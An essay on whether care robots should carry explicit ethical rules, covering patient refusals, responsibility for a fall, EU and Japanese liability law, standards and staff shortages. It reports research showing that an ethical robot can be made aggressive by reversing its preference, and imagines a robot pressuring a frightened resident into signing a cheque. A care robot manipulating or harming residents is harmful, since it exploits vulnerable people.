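- It has to weigh one person's safety against another's, as a robot triage nurse would if there were too little medicine.
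- Safety conflicts with something else that matters, as when a patient chooses not to take her tablets.

They add the condition that leaving the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate. Their main example is a self-driving car about to crash, where there is no time to ask anyone. Care is usually slower. If a woman refuses a tablet, a nurse can often come and talk to her within the hour, so the condition rules out many of the decisions that a care robot might otherwise make alone. The robot would still need a rule about when to call the nurse, and calling is not morally neutral if the woman has asked it to leave the matter alone.

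Safety and ethics can also work together in one machine. Adam Poulsen describes a wheelchair that normally drives itself but lets an impatient user take the controls, because independence matters to him. If he is about to hit somebody, the wheelchair takes them back. Poulsen would always put safety first. That rule is sensible for a wheelchair, where safety means not hitting people, but poor for feeding, where it could justify keeping Fossa's patient alive against her will.

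Defenders of moral machines do less well when van Wynsberghe and Robbins ask whether a robot should obey an old person at home who tells it to fetch a fourth glass of wine. Poulsen puts wellbeing before pleasure, so his robot would presumably refuse. The Andersons would have the robot follow the doctor's instructions, and contact the doctor if heavy drinking could be a sign of depression or interact badly with a medicine. Neely thinks the answer depends on the robot's job. A robot that helps with physical tasks should bring the wine, but one that the person has accepted as a guardian of her health should probably refuse, unless she is dying and the wine would cheer her up. Formosa and Ryan point out that a relative would usually just bring the wine.

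People disagree a lot about whether a care robot should bring someone another glass of wine, which suggests that no manufacturer should build in a universal answer. But a robot with no rule about wine will keep bringing it however much the person has drunk. That is also an ethical policy, and the designer may have chosen it without noticing. The drinker is normally the best person to choose the rule, at a time when she is sober.

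Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want a moratorium on selling robots that are said to have ethical reasoning skills. Winfield replied in 2019 that this was premature because the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes. It might still be useful to ban the advertising claim, since calling a robot "moral" encourages people to believe that it cares about them. Banning the rules themselves would achieve little, because a company could call the same software a safety feature.

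Their objection applies only to robots with explicit ethical rules. They accept robots in hospitals and care homes, and think these can provide a valuable service. The objection mostly fails as a case against ethical rules, because making a robot physically safe doesn't settle how it should respond to a refusal. It works much better as a warning against adding ethical reasoning to machines that don't need it, which probably include most hoists and delivery robots. Alejandro Rosas, in the joint reply, goes further and thinks that today's healthcare robots need only fixed instructions of the form "if the facts are p, do x", with the ethical principles left to the programmers.

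### Do moral decisions fit into rules?

A care robot may need ethics but be unable to have it. *Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) argues for this with a story about Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do everything they can, the father will most likely live another ten years in worse health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam cannot decide, so he installs an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests, and sleeps soundly.

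Sparrow expects most readers to find Adam shallow for taking an app's advice on a moral decision. Nobody would say that about a man who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or who trusts a mechanic to explain a strange noise in his car. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow argues that anyone competent could do the sum or diagnose the engine for him, whereas a moral decision belongs to the particular person who faces it. If Adam later feels remorse, it will be for what he did, whatever the app advised.

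The source of moral advice also matters. The same remark about grief may be profound from somebody who has lost a parent but banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such experience to speak from, and Sparrow struggles to imagine one that could feel remorse. He concludes that machines cannot be ethical at all, and that their designers and users do whatever ethics is involved.

The designers of ethical care robots could accept most of Sparrow's argument, since most of them are not trying to build full ethical agents. His argument is a good reason not to let a robot decide whether Adam's father lives, but a much weaker reason to object to a rule about when to call a nurse, because the people who wrote the rule can explain, defend and regret it.

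In *On the Possibility of Moral Machines*, Gogoshin (2023) grants that ethics is more complicated than many engineers assume but is less pessimistic than Sparrow. In Gogoshin's version of the story, the adviser is an AI called Hal, which has observed Adam long enough to predict most of his choices. Adam cannot decide what to do and has little time left. Hal helps him see which decision best fits his own values and his father's, and Adam remains responsible for it. This seems much less shallow than following a panel of strangers, and it resembles Misselhorn's moral avatar. But a prediction of what Adam would choose is less useful if he has never faced anything like this before, which is probably why he cannot decide.

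Gogoshin also points out that when people act wrongly in everyday life, it is more often because they are selfish, impulsive or inattentive than because they don't know what is right. This is a better argument for care robots than the story about Hal. A night nurse may know that she should check on a resident every two hours and still miss a round because she is exhausted, while a robot doesn't need to feel remorse to make the round on time.

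An older objection goes back to Aristotle's idea of practical wisdom, the trained judgement that lets an experienced person see what a situation requires. On this view, carers work out what good care is while giving it, so nobody can write it down beforehand. Kimani (2026), in *Care ethics and the transformation of care in an age of artificial intelligence*, gives the example of a machine that dispenses the right drug at the right dose but cannot tell that the patient seems more confused than yesterday, or sense a problem that the data do not yet show. Kimani expects machines to get better at combining such signs, but argues that they will still recognise only patterns within the limits of their training, whereas a nurse can notice something she has never seen before.

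Poulsen draws the opposite conclusion from the same premise. He argues that if good care depends on decisions made on the spot, a care robot must be able to make some of them, or it will treat everyone alike. Both arguments have some merit, because a robot that can't adjust to the patient gives poor care, and one that can may still adjust badly.

Designers have three main ways to cope with the gap between a robot's rules and good judgement. One is to add exception clauses, which let experienced carers put some of what they have learned into the rules. These clauses cover only situations that somebody has already met or imagined, so they narrow the gap but never close it.

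Engineers can also limit what the robot does. Formosa and Ryan explain that Robbins, a critic of moral machines, later developed this idea as "envelopment". A dishwasher washes dishes inside a box, so it never has to avoid hitting anyone with a plate, as a humanoid robot at the sink would. Engineers envelop an AI system when they know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries. Formosa and Ryan object that this would be too restrictive for self-driving cars, which would need roads without pedestrians or human drivers. A robot that only reminds people to take tablets is much easier to envelop, but limiting its task doesn't remove every complication. A man may stop taking his tablets because his wife has died. The robot should detect that he has refused them three days running and alert someone who understands grief, but it doesn't need to understand grief itself.

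The third way is to hand hard cases to staff. Sparrow thinks his argument also applies to this approach, because the robot first has to recognise that a case is hard. One answer is to let the robot act alone only in situations on a short list and have it call a person for everything else. It then only has to recognise that a situation is not on the list, which is easier but still not foolproof. For example, a resident who agrees to a bath because she is afraid of the robot can look the same to it as one who wants a bath.

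A machine that stops whenever it meets a moral question also has a practical drawback. Fossa observes that it does not really work autonomously, so fewer people will want it. A care home with one nurse on duty at night may have bought the robot because she cannot come every time a resident needs help. The more the robot may do alone, the more it helps her, but the more often it will make a decision that she would have made differently.

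The difficulty of putting ethics into rules is a problem for any care robot, including one without explicit ethical rules. A robot that washes people by a fixed routine also reflects somebody's view of how to treat them, and it has even less room for exceptions. This difficulty is a reason to limit what any robot does without a person involved. If two robots have the same freedom to act, the one with readable rules is at least easier to correct.

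### Robots that bend rules and people who change them

A good carer sometimes breaks a rule for the patient's benefit, such as by letting a dying man's dog into the ward. Ramanayake and Nallur's tunable robot can do something similar when a practitioner's past judgements support it. In an earlier paper with another colleague, they called this approach "pro-social rule breaking".

This partly answers the claim that good care comes from practice, because the robot uses the judgements of somebody who has practised. But it has only the decisions and whatever facts the designers chose to record. Suppose the practitioner let a patient skip a painkiller because of the look on his face, and the record contains only the drug and the number of missed doses. The robot may then copy her decision for a patient who looks quite different. Letting the robot break rules also makes it harder to check. An engineer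 can test whether a robot always calls for help within four minutes, but a robot that may break that rule for good reasons could fail the test and still be working as intended. Some rules, such as the one against holding a resident down on a visitor's orders, should probably allow no exceptions.

People may also change a robot's rules to cause harm. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) report three experiments in which they modified an ethical robot to behave competitively or even aggressively. They found this remarkably easy, and Winfield says in the joint reply that they changed less than one line of code. It is easy because a robot that can predict which of its actions would help a person can usually also predict which would hurt her. Someone can then make the robot harmful by reversing its preference, without having to rebuild its ability to predict, which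 is the difficult part.

People could use what a care robot knows about a resident to manipulate her, without having to hack it. If the robot can tell that she is frightened of being left alone, it can stay with her, but a cruel or greedy relative with the password could have it threaten to leave unless she signs a cheque. Less dramatically, a care home could adjust the settings so that the robot keeps talking until residents agree to go to bed at seven.

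Vanderelst and Winfield still favour building ethical robots, but they conclude that engineering alone cannot prevent misuse and that laws will have to do it. People can misuse an ordinary lifting robot too, since arms that can pick up a patient can also crush one. Winfield thinks ethical robots are unusually vulnerable because a few lines of code hold all their ethical rules and tampering with them could have such serious consequences. This counts against explicit rules, although it applies more to robots that predict how their actions will affect people than to those with a dozen fixed clauses. But keeping the rules in one file also lets a care home lock it and record every change, which is harder if the robot's treatment of people depends on thousands of settings throughout its software.

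### Does care need a carer who can be affected?

Robert Sparrow and Linda Sparrow would object to care robots even if the rules were excellent and nobody tampered with them. In a 2006 article, quoted by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, they imagine a home for old people "where robots reign supreme". Robots wash, feed, monitor and entertain the residents, who never need to deal with any people except one another and visiting relatives or community workers. The Sparrows think this would clearly be a dystopia. According to Kimani's summary of their argument, using machines for intimate care may also gradually change what people regard as adequate care.

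Amanda and Noel Sharkey's *Granny and the robots* (2012) is more moderate. Besides deception of patients, they worry about reduced human contact, old people feeling treated as objects, loss of privacy and liberty, and how much control old people should have over the robots. For example, a robot that lifts a patient without speaking may make her feel like an object, even if it lifts her safely. But the Sharkeys also think robots could make old people less dependent and give them more chances to meet others, if people introduce the machines with foresight and careful guidelines.

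Many people share the unease. *The Increasing Centrality of Robotic Technology in the Context of Nursing Care* (Gibelli, Ricci and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2014 survey in 27 European countries. More than half of respondents strongly opposed receiving care from robots, and nearly 90% were uncomfortable with robots caring for children or the elderly. The survey is old, and respondents had probably never met such a robot. Someone could also dislike the idea of robot care in general and still prefer a machine to a stranger for help using the toilet.

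In a 2011 article, Shannon Vallor argued that writers on care robots had concentrated on patients and neglected how caring for others can benefit carers morally, since they may become more patient and empathetic by doing it. She later warned of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral work to machines get worse at it. Poulsen compares this fear to Socrates' complaint that writing would make people forgetful, and expects it to prove just as unfounded. Formosa and Ryan think people will have plenty of other opportunities to practise morality, but they consider care an area for caution because it exercises important moral skills and involves vulnerable people.

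Neither side has measured moral skill before and after a robot arrives, but Kimani suggests how it might be lost. A doctor who depends on test results stops developing the judgement to spot what the tests miss, and a carer who watches a screen of alerts may similarly stop noticing needs that no sensor records. That seems quite likely. But many people look after relatives because nobody else will, and some become bitter and exhausted. Vallor herself accepts that robots might help carers keep going.

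Kimani's own argument uses four phases of care described by the political theorist Joan Tronto. She thinks that each of them changes when a machine takes over:

| Phase | What a human carer does | What it becomes with a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Attentiveness | Notices a need and feels that it makes a claim on her | Sensing |
| Responsibility | Makes the person's need her own concern | Oversight, divided among designers, staff and institutions |
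| Competence | Meets the need well for this particular person | Optimisation |
| Responsiveness | Notices how the person receives the care and is affected by it | Adaptation to feedback |

Kimani gives the example of a person with dementia whose agitation subsides when a robot makes soothing sounds and movements. She thinks this visible success hides a loss, because a human carer would have calmed the patient as part of a relationship, while the robot "cannot be affected in return".

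A loss that doesn't show in the outcome is hard to weigh. If the patient is comfortable and has company at other times of the day, she may not be missing much. Kimani's argument is stronger when the loss has consequences. A carer who finds the agitation upsetting may wonder what is causing it and discover that the patient is in pain, whereas a robot that only soothes her could hide the pain for days. A rule could cover part of this, for example by making the robot report any agitation that comes back after an hour.

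Some evidence also suggests that people value the feeling behind the words. Kimani cites research in which patients rated AI-written responses as highly empathetic, but trusted them less and found them less satisfying once they learned that a machine had written them. A robot that tells patients it is a machine may therefore comfort them less, even if it imitates empathy well.

Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, reach a similar conclusion from nursing theory. They draw on Katie Eriksson, who saw caring as a compassionate response to another person's suffering, with tasks as only one part of it. Her conditions for caring include responsibility and "ethical freedom", the freedom to judge what would be good for this patient and to act on that judgment. A robot can follow ethical guidelines, but Andtfolk and Estman argue that following rules amounts to neither.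 On their view, no improvement to the rules would make the robot a carer in the full sense.

Theories of this kind exclude robots almost by definition. Gibelli and colleagues note that the classic theories of nursing date from a time when only humans provided care. In one of them, Virginia Henderson asks the nurse to "get inside the patient's skin", which a robot clearly can't do. But a decent nurse with eleven other patients may not manage it either. A fair comparison would consider how both robots and nurses perform in practice, rather than relying on ideal nurses or advertisers' claims about robots.

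### Tasks for robots and relationships for people

The legal philosopher John Danaher, writing for the IEET, doubts that the Sparrows' home is clearly a dystopia. His detailed objections are to a related argument by Mark Coeckelbergh, who lists ten features of good care and thinks robots will undermine some of them if they appear to take over from human carers. Danaher says that listing a significant amount of human contact as one of these features settles the question against robots in advance, and that the real issue is what human contact provides, such as empathy.

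He replies that robots might one day be persons with inner lives. He also argues that people never have direct access to anyone else's inner life and judge others by how they behave, so a robot that behaved just like a good carer could fill the same role. Finally, he says that robots can often add to human relationships instead of undermining them.

The first reply doesn't help a care home now, and if it came true, the home would have obligations to the robot. The second has drawn several objections. Against a similar view, *Moral zombies* argues that engineers might never build a machine that fully matches human moral behaviour, and Danaher agrees that care robots are unlikely to do so soon. *Driving phronesis as a milestone for engineering autonomous vehicles*, a paper on self-driving cars, adds that a virtuous person has to act for the right reasons, and behaviour may reveal nothing about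 an agent's reasons. Most patients would probably care much more about a friend's reasons than about those of whoever changes their sheets.

The Andersons, by contrast, argue in the joint reply that feelings often lead people to behave badly, so an ethical robot is better off without them as long as it can recognise the feelings of others and respond properly. A robot without feelings will never slap a resident out of frustration. This is a considerable advantage in doing tasks without cruelty, but such a robot can't be glad to see a lonely resident.

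Danaher's third reply is the best of them, and the nursing theorists largely share it. Andtfolk and Estman would let robots monitor patients, give information and help with routine tasks, so that staff have more time to be with people. Whether staff actually gain that time should be measured. Separating tasks from relationships is also difficult, because they often happen together. A resident may have her longest conversation of the day during her bath, and she loses it if a robot takes over the bath and nobody comes to talk to her afterwards.

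Van Wynsberghe, who opposes moral machines, has a more precise way to divide the work. Her care-centred design uses Tronto's phases to examine how a proposed robot would change a particular practice in a particular place. She compares a robot that lifts a patient by itself with a powered suit that helps a nurse lift him. Both spare the nurse's back, but a nurse wearing the suit still holds the patient and sees his face, so she can notice if he is frightened or in pain. The lifting robot might be the better choice for a man who lives alone and hates waiting for someone to get him out of bed.

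Lack of feeling is an objection to every care robot that replaces a person, whether or not it has ethical rules. It is only a weak objection to the powered suit. Good rules cannot make a robot care, but they could limit some of the damage. A robot could ask each resident whether she would rather have a person bathe her, and call one if she says yes. It could also track how long she has gone without a visit and tell the staff when it has been too long. Neither rule would help in the Sparrows' home, where there is no nurse to call.

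## Who answers for what a care robot does?

A care robot that can call a nurse can still make a decision that ends badly. Suppose an 84-year-old woman in a care home gets out of bed at night to go to the bathroom. The robot offers her its arm, and she tells it to go away. Its rules require it to accept a refusal unless the person is confused. It detects no confusion, so it stands back, and she falls and breaks her hip.

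Blaming the robot would achieve nothing. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) argues that blame and punishment make sense only if they can affect their target, physically or mentally, and that they cannot affect current machines. The home could switch the robot off or rewrite its rules, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment. The robot did play a part in the fall, but a loose carpet can also contribute to a fall without being to blame. Andtfolk and Estman leave responsibility with carers, designers and institutions, while the Andersons want designers to bear the blame.

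### Tracing the blame for one fall

The manufacturer is to blame if the robot misheard her because of a fault that proper testing would have found. It may also be to blame if it recommended the robot for people with dementia in its brochure, even though the robot cannot detect when they are confused.

The people who wrote the rule may have overlooked a case. For example, a woman who has taken a sleeping tablet can be clear-headed but unsteady on her feet, so the exception for confusion doesn't cover her. If any pharmacist could have told them this, they should have asked one. If they consulted widely, tested the rule against past incidents and still missed a rare case, it is hard to call them careless.

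The care home decides what information the robot has and how many nurses work at night. Its managers would have to answer for the outcome if a doctor prescribed tablets on Monday and nobody had entered them in the robot's records by Wednesday. They would also have to answer for it if the home had let one of its two night nurses go when the robot arrived, and so nobody could reach a resident in time.

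The nurse on duty is the easiest person to blame because she was there. If the robot alerted her and she ignored it to finish a film, she deserves the blame. But the robot may send forty alerts a night, nearly all of them trivial, to a nurse who is looking after thirty residents alone. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on robot swarms in emergencies, calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish. The operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. Kimani, in *Care ethics and the transformation of care*, adds that this can happen without anyone being negligent. The system can work as designed while one person's need goes unnoticed.

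The patient may have understood the risk and preferred to walk alone, in which case perhaps nobody did anything wrong. The patient could also have fallen if a human nurse had respected the same refusal, and the fall alone doesn't show that the rule was bad.

The home may face criticism whatever the robot does. *Ethics 4.0* describes a study in which people judged a robot or human nurse whose patient refused medicine. Participants, who were not health professionals, found it more morally acceptable to respect the refusal, whether the nurse was a robot or a human. But they saw a nurse who overrode the refusal to protect the patient's health as more competent and trustworthy.

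Several people may also share the blame. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, and nobody had checked them. The ship was also unstable. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the disaster to illustrate the "problem of many hands", in which several people are responsible but it is very hard to work out how much blame each deserves. Care robots will probably cause more cases like this than cases in which nobody is to blame.

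### Is there a responsibility gap?

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that there are cases with nobody to blame. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator can predict what the machine will do from its manual, and if it does something else, the manufacturer built it badly.
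3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. So when such a machine hurts somebody, there may be nobody whom it is fair to hold responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, which learns that galloping saves its battery and injures a child while galloping round the flat. Another is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, where, as Matthias points out, there is no specialist to check each diagnosis. Similarly, a care home that buys a robot because it has too few night nurses may not have enough nurses to check what the robot does.

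The last step of this argument is weak. A manufacturer that cannot predict how its robot will move knows this, and can still decide whether to sell the robot for use around frail people. Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a machine without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate matter and doubts that a safer alternative will always exist. For a care robot, a safer alternative often does exist. The manufacturer could, for example, stop the robot from changing its gait after it leaves the factory.

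The argument also has little force against explicit rules. Matthias himself says that people can inspect and correct the knowledge in a symbolic system, which stores it as distinct statements, but cannot read what a neural network has learned in the same way. A fixed list of SLEEC rules is symbolic. However, the software that decides whether the woman refused, or whether she is confused, will often be a neural network, and explicit rules do not solve the problem for that software.

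*Crisis Governance at the Joints* lists four kinds of responsibility gap. Explicit rules and good logs would help with some more than others:

| Gap | What is missing after the fall | How much explicit, logged rules help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it is fair to blame | Partly, because the log shows which clause applied and the home can find out who approved it |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain why the robot stood back | A lot, if the robot perceived her correctly |
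| Public accountability | An explanation to citizens from public bodies | Only if inspectors or courts can read the log |
| Active responsibility | Anyone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the fall | A little, because writing exceptions makes people think about falls in advance |

A log has to record enough detail to explain a single event. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposal for certified records of what autonomous software agents do, distinguishes auditing a system, which can be done through its documents and procedures, from finding the cause of one event, which takes a record of what happened. An entry reading "Refusal accepted, 02:14" would not be enough. Investigators would want to know what the robot heard, how it judged the resident's confusion, which version of the rules it was running and whether an alert reached the nurse. A sound recording would be the most useful evidence,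 but the home would then be recording residents in their bedrooms at night.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the usual concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be replaced by two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". A similar distinction matters for the nurse. Logs can help people find out what she did, but they don't give her more control over a robot she had no practical way to stop.

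The family may still be dissatisfied even when the records are good. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* discusses Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone for harm a robot caused but find no suitable target. Many of them would not accept an insurance payment as a substitute for punishment. Their anger is understandable, but it doesn't justify punishing a nurse who did nothing wrong.

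### What European law requires

The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) asked who is responsible for a robot's errors, but left liability out because no widely accepted approach had emerged. The European Union has since rewritten much of the relevant law. On 5 December 2026, a good deal of it does not yet apply:

| Law | Which care robots it covers | When it applies |
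|---|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Those with a medical purpose, such as monitoring a disease or compensating for a disability | Since May 2021 |
| AI Act, disclosure | Those that use AI to interact directly with people | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Product Liability Directive | Those that reach the market after 8 December 2026 | From 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | Most robots with powered moving parts | From 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive |
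| AI Act, high-risk uses | Those with a use on the Act's list, such as recognising emotions | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk products | Medical devices that need outside assessment and in which AI is the device or a safety component | From 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery Regulation, new AI requirements | Other high-risk machines in which AI performs a safety function | By 2 August 2028 |

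None of these laws requires a care robot to hold explicit ethical rules.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation comes closest to regulating how a care robot behaves. It requires autonomous machines whose behaviour or logic evolves by itself to stay within their defined task and space, and people must be able to correct them at any time. Where relevant, these machines must also tell their operators what they are going to do and why. The Regulation defines an operator as someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine. If a nurse instructs the robot to lift a resident, the nurse is the operator, so the duty to explain doesn't clearly extend to the resident.

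Other requirements also apply to fixed rules. The machine must collect evidence of any change to its software, which partly addresses Winfield's worry about tampering. Neither operators nor the machine may change its settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. This would limit both a care home that wants to load new rules and a robot that learns its user's values.

Manufacturers often have fewer legal duties for a robot with fixed rules than for one that learns. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning and evolve by themselves. The AI Act's preamble also excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The limits of this exclusion are uncertain because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, includes expert systems and other symbolic AI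 in its list of technologies for assessors. Manufacturers may still have a legal incentive to use explicit rules.

The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk requirements, which include managing risks, keeping logs and making human oversight possible, because standards and national authorities were not ready. Out of kindness, someone might add an exception clause that relies on a dressing robot estimating distress from heart rate. The robot may then count as recognising emotions, which could unexpectedly make the whole system high-risk.

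Even after the new dates, a model already on the market can stay on sale without meeting these requirements unless its design changes significantly. A private care home could therefore buy a new robot in 2029 that meets none of them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The disclosure duty was not postponed, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Companies must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. Most people can see that a robot is a machine, but some residents with dementia cannot, and it is unclear how much a single announcement would help them.

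Whether a robot is a medical device depends largely on how its manufacturer intends it to be used. Johnston notes that the United States has approved Paro, the robot seal, as a therapeutic device, and that Australian law might cover a robot that helps dementia patients communicate. In the EU, a robot that reminds people of appointments is probably an ordinary product, but the same robot sold for managing heart disease could be a medical device. Its manufacturer would then need clinical evidence and would have to report serious incidents to the authorities.

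### Who pays for the broken hip?

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Robots already on the market stay under the 1985 rules.

The woman would have to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider the needs of the product's intended users and, if the product's very purpose is to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. That failure helps her case if the manufacturer sold the robot to prevent falls. The manufacturer could reply that an adult of sound mind is entitled to expect a robot to leave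 her alone when she asks.

Under the directive, once a claimant shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the robot's logs. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. The court can also presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption.

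The Machinery Regulation requires certain self-evolving machines to keep data on safety decisions for only one year, and only so that authorities can check compliance. The woman has three years to sue, so the most useful data may be gone before she does. A care home could avoid this by requiring longer storage when it buys the robot.

A mistake by the nurse would not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the patient, but the patient's own fault could. The manufacturer's lawyers might well argue that the patient was at fault for refusing help. Courts should be very reluctant to agree, because a right to refuse help is worth much less if people lose compensation for using it.

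A care home could become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a robot outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service or makes it available on the market. Choosing between settings that the manufacturer provides probably doesn't count as a substantial modification, but writing a new rule that leaves unsteady residents to walk alone might, if the manufacturer did not foresee the change and it increases the danger. This risk is a serious obstacle to letting homes and residents write their own rules, since a cautious home will keep the factory settings.

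The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. Injury includes medically recognised psychological harm, but not every loss of dignity or freedom. If a robot fed a woman against her will and did her no medical harm, as in Fossa's example, she would have no claim under the directive. She would have to rely on other national laws, such as those on assault or negligent care.

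### How Japan compares

Japan has promoted care robots for many years and regulates them more lightly than the EU does. Like EU law, its Product Liability Act of 1994 makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of negligence. But the Act covers only movable objects, so a company that sells a set of rules as software is not liable under it. If those rules make a robot unsafe, the robot's manufacturer can be liable. The Act has no equivalent of the EU's new presumptions, so a woman who broke her hip in Osaka would generally have to prove the defect herself. She could also sue the care home for negligence, as she could in Europe.

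Japan's AI law of 2025 mainly promotes research and use, and sets no penalties. The country has put more effort into safety testing. A national project that began in 2009 developed tests for service robots and contributed to the international standard ISO 13482. In 2014 Panasonic's Resyone, a bed that partly detaches to form a wheelchair, was among the first products certified under that standard. Japanese law doesn't require care robots to have explicit ethical rules either.

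### What the standards ask for

Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but they influence what buyers and courts expect of a careful manufacturer. Three are especially relevant:

| Standard | What it covers | Does it require the robot to hold ethical rules? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482 | Physical safety | No |
| BS 8611:2023 | Ethical hazards of robots | No |
| IEEE 7000-2021 | How design teams handle ethical values | No |

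The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers robots that do chores, support a person's movements or carry people. It requires manufacturers to ensure that a robot's wrong decisions do not create unacceptable risks of physical harm. A robot could therefore meet the standard and still tell a resident's daughter everything about her parent. The second edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting approval in June 2026. It excludes medical applications. DIN's *Robotics* shows that the new title replaces "personal care robots" with "service robots".

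BS 8611 is a British guide that extends the idea of a hazard to ethics. Designers look for ways a robot could deceive people, invade their privacy or make them too dependent, then estimate and reduce each risk, as they would for a physical hazard such as a sharp edge. For example, they might reduce the risk of deception without any ethical software by making a robot look less like an animal.

Under IEEE 7000, a design team asks the people whom a system will affect what they value, ranks those values and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace through the design. This resembles how Townsend and colleagues turn a principle into a rule. A team could use the process to write SLEEC rules, or could decide to remove the camera instead. A manufacturer that followed all three standards would have a safer product that takes better account of people's values, but might still not have specified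 what the robot should do when a woman refuses its arm.

### The proposal for electronic persons

In February 2017 a European Parliament resolution led by the Luxembourg politician Mady Delvaux asked the European Commission to consider other ways to deal with liability, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The option that got the most attention was to give the most sophisticated autonomous robots, in the long run, the status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. Johnston notes that the committee report behind the resolution also recommended a voluntary code of conduct for robot manufacturers.

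The proposal to make robots electronic persons did not imply that they have moral status. A company is a legal person that can own money and appear in court, though nobody thinks it has feelings, and an electronic person could have been similar.

Critics still opposed legal personhood for robots, with good reason. In 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter accusing the European Parliament of overestimating what robots can do. They argued that a legal status modelled on that of human beings would give robots human rights, while one modelled on that of companies would require people behind the robot to direct it. The EU's Economic and Social Committee warned that manufacturers would have less reason to prevent harm if robots were liable for it. Joanna Bryson and two legal scholars argued that people could use robots with legal personhood to shield themselves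 from the law.

The liability objection to making care robots legal persons seems decisive. A robot has only the money that somebody gives it. If its account holds 10,000 euros and the woman's care costs 60,000, she goes without the other 50,000 unless a human or company pays it. Compulsory insurance would protect her just as well without making the robot a legal person.

The European Commission never proposed legal personality for AI systems, and in October 2020 the European Parliament itself called for the law to make clear that they have none. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025, so victims must rely on the Product Liability Directive and national law.

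Responsibility is still debated for other kinds of AI. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses software agents that keep running after their owner dies, or whose owner hides behind anonymous shell companies. A care robot might also outlive its owner, but it has a manufacturer, a serial number and usually a care home or family that can switch it off.

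## Would such robots relieve the pressure of an ageing population?

Most care homes willing to accept the legal risks of a robot are short of staff. According to the WHO's *Ageing*, the world had 1 billion people aged 60 or over in 2019 and will have 1.4 billion by 2030 and 2.1 billion by 2050. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, has 33 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age. DevelopmentAid's *Aging populations to pile pressure on pension systems* reports that the OECD expects this number to reach 52 by 2050, with the steepest rise in South Korea.

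So far, care workforces have only kept pace with the number of older people. The OECD counted an average of five paid long-term care workers per 100 people aged 65 or over in both 2013 and 2023. National figures range from 13 in Norway to 0.2 in Greece. Keeping the average at five means hiring as fast as the older population grows, which gets harder as the working-age population shrinks.

### How many carers are missing?

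Japan publishes the most detailed figures. Japan's health ministry, in *第９期介護保険事業計画に基づく介護職員の必要数について*, adds up the prefectures' estimates of how many care workers they will need:

| Year | Care workers in Japan |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.15 million employed |
| 2026 | 2.40 million needed |
| 2040 | 2.72 million needed |

These figures count part-timers as whole people. The 2.15 million workers of 2022 did the work of about 1.63 million full-time staff.

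Japan's care workforce fell to 2.126 million in 2023, its first decline since the country introduced care insurance in 2000, according to the ministry. APPSO's *护理机器人首次独立把“老人”抱上轮椅* (2026) reports that it grew by only 487 people in 2024. If it stayed at that size until 2040, robots would have to take over about 22% of all care work to close the staffing gap by themselves.

China's reported shortage of carers is much larger. Wang Yan (2026), in *550万护理缺口，养老机器人能填补吗？*, cites a report from a government research centre that estimates China needs about 6 million carers and has about 500,000. Families have traditionally done most of this work, so at least some of the 5.5 million missing carers would do work that nobody was previously paid to do. Wang also warns against reading the figure as a market for 5.5 million robots.

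### Why ethical rules might save labour

A care robot needs no sleep or wages, and nobody asks whether it is willing to work on holidays, because its designers assume that it has no interests. Explicit ethical rules are supposed to add to these advantages by reducing supervision. A nurse has to be present whenever a robot that cannot make decisions offers a patient a tablet. If she trusts the robot to accept it when a patient refuses a vitamin pill, and to call her when a patient refuses insulin, she can spend that time with another patient.

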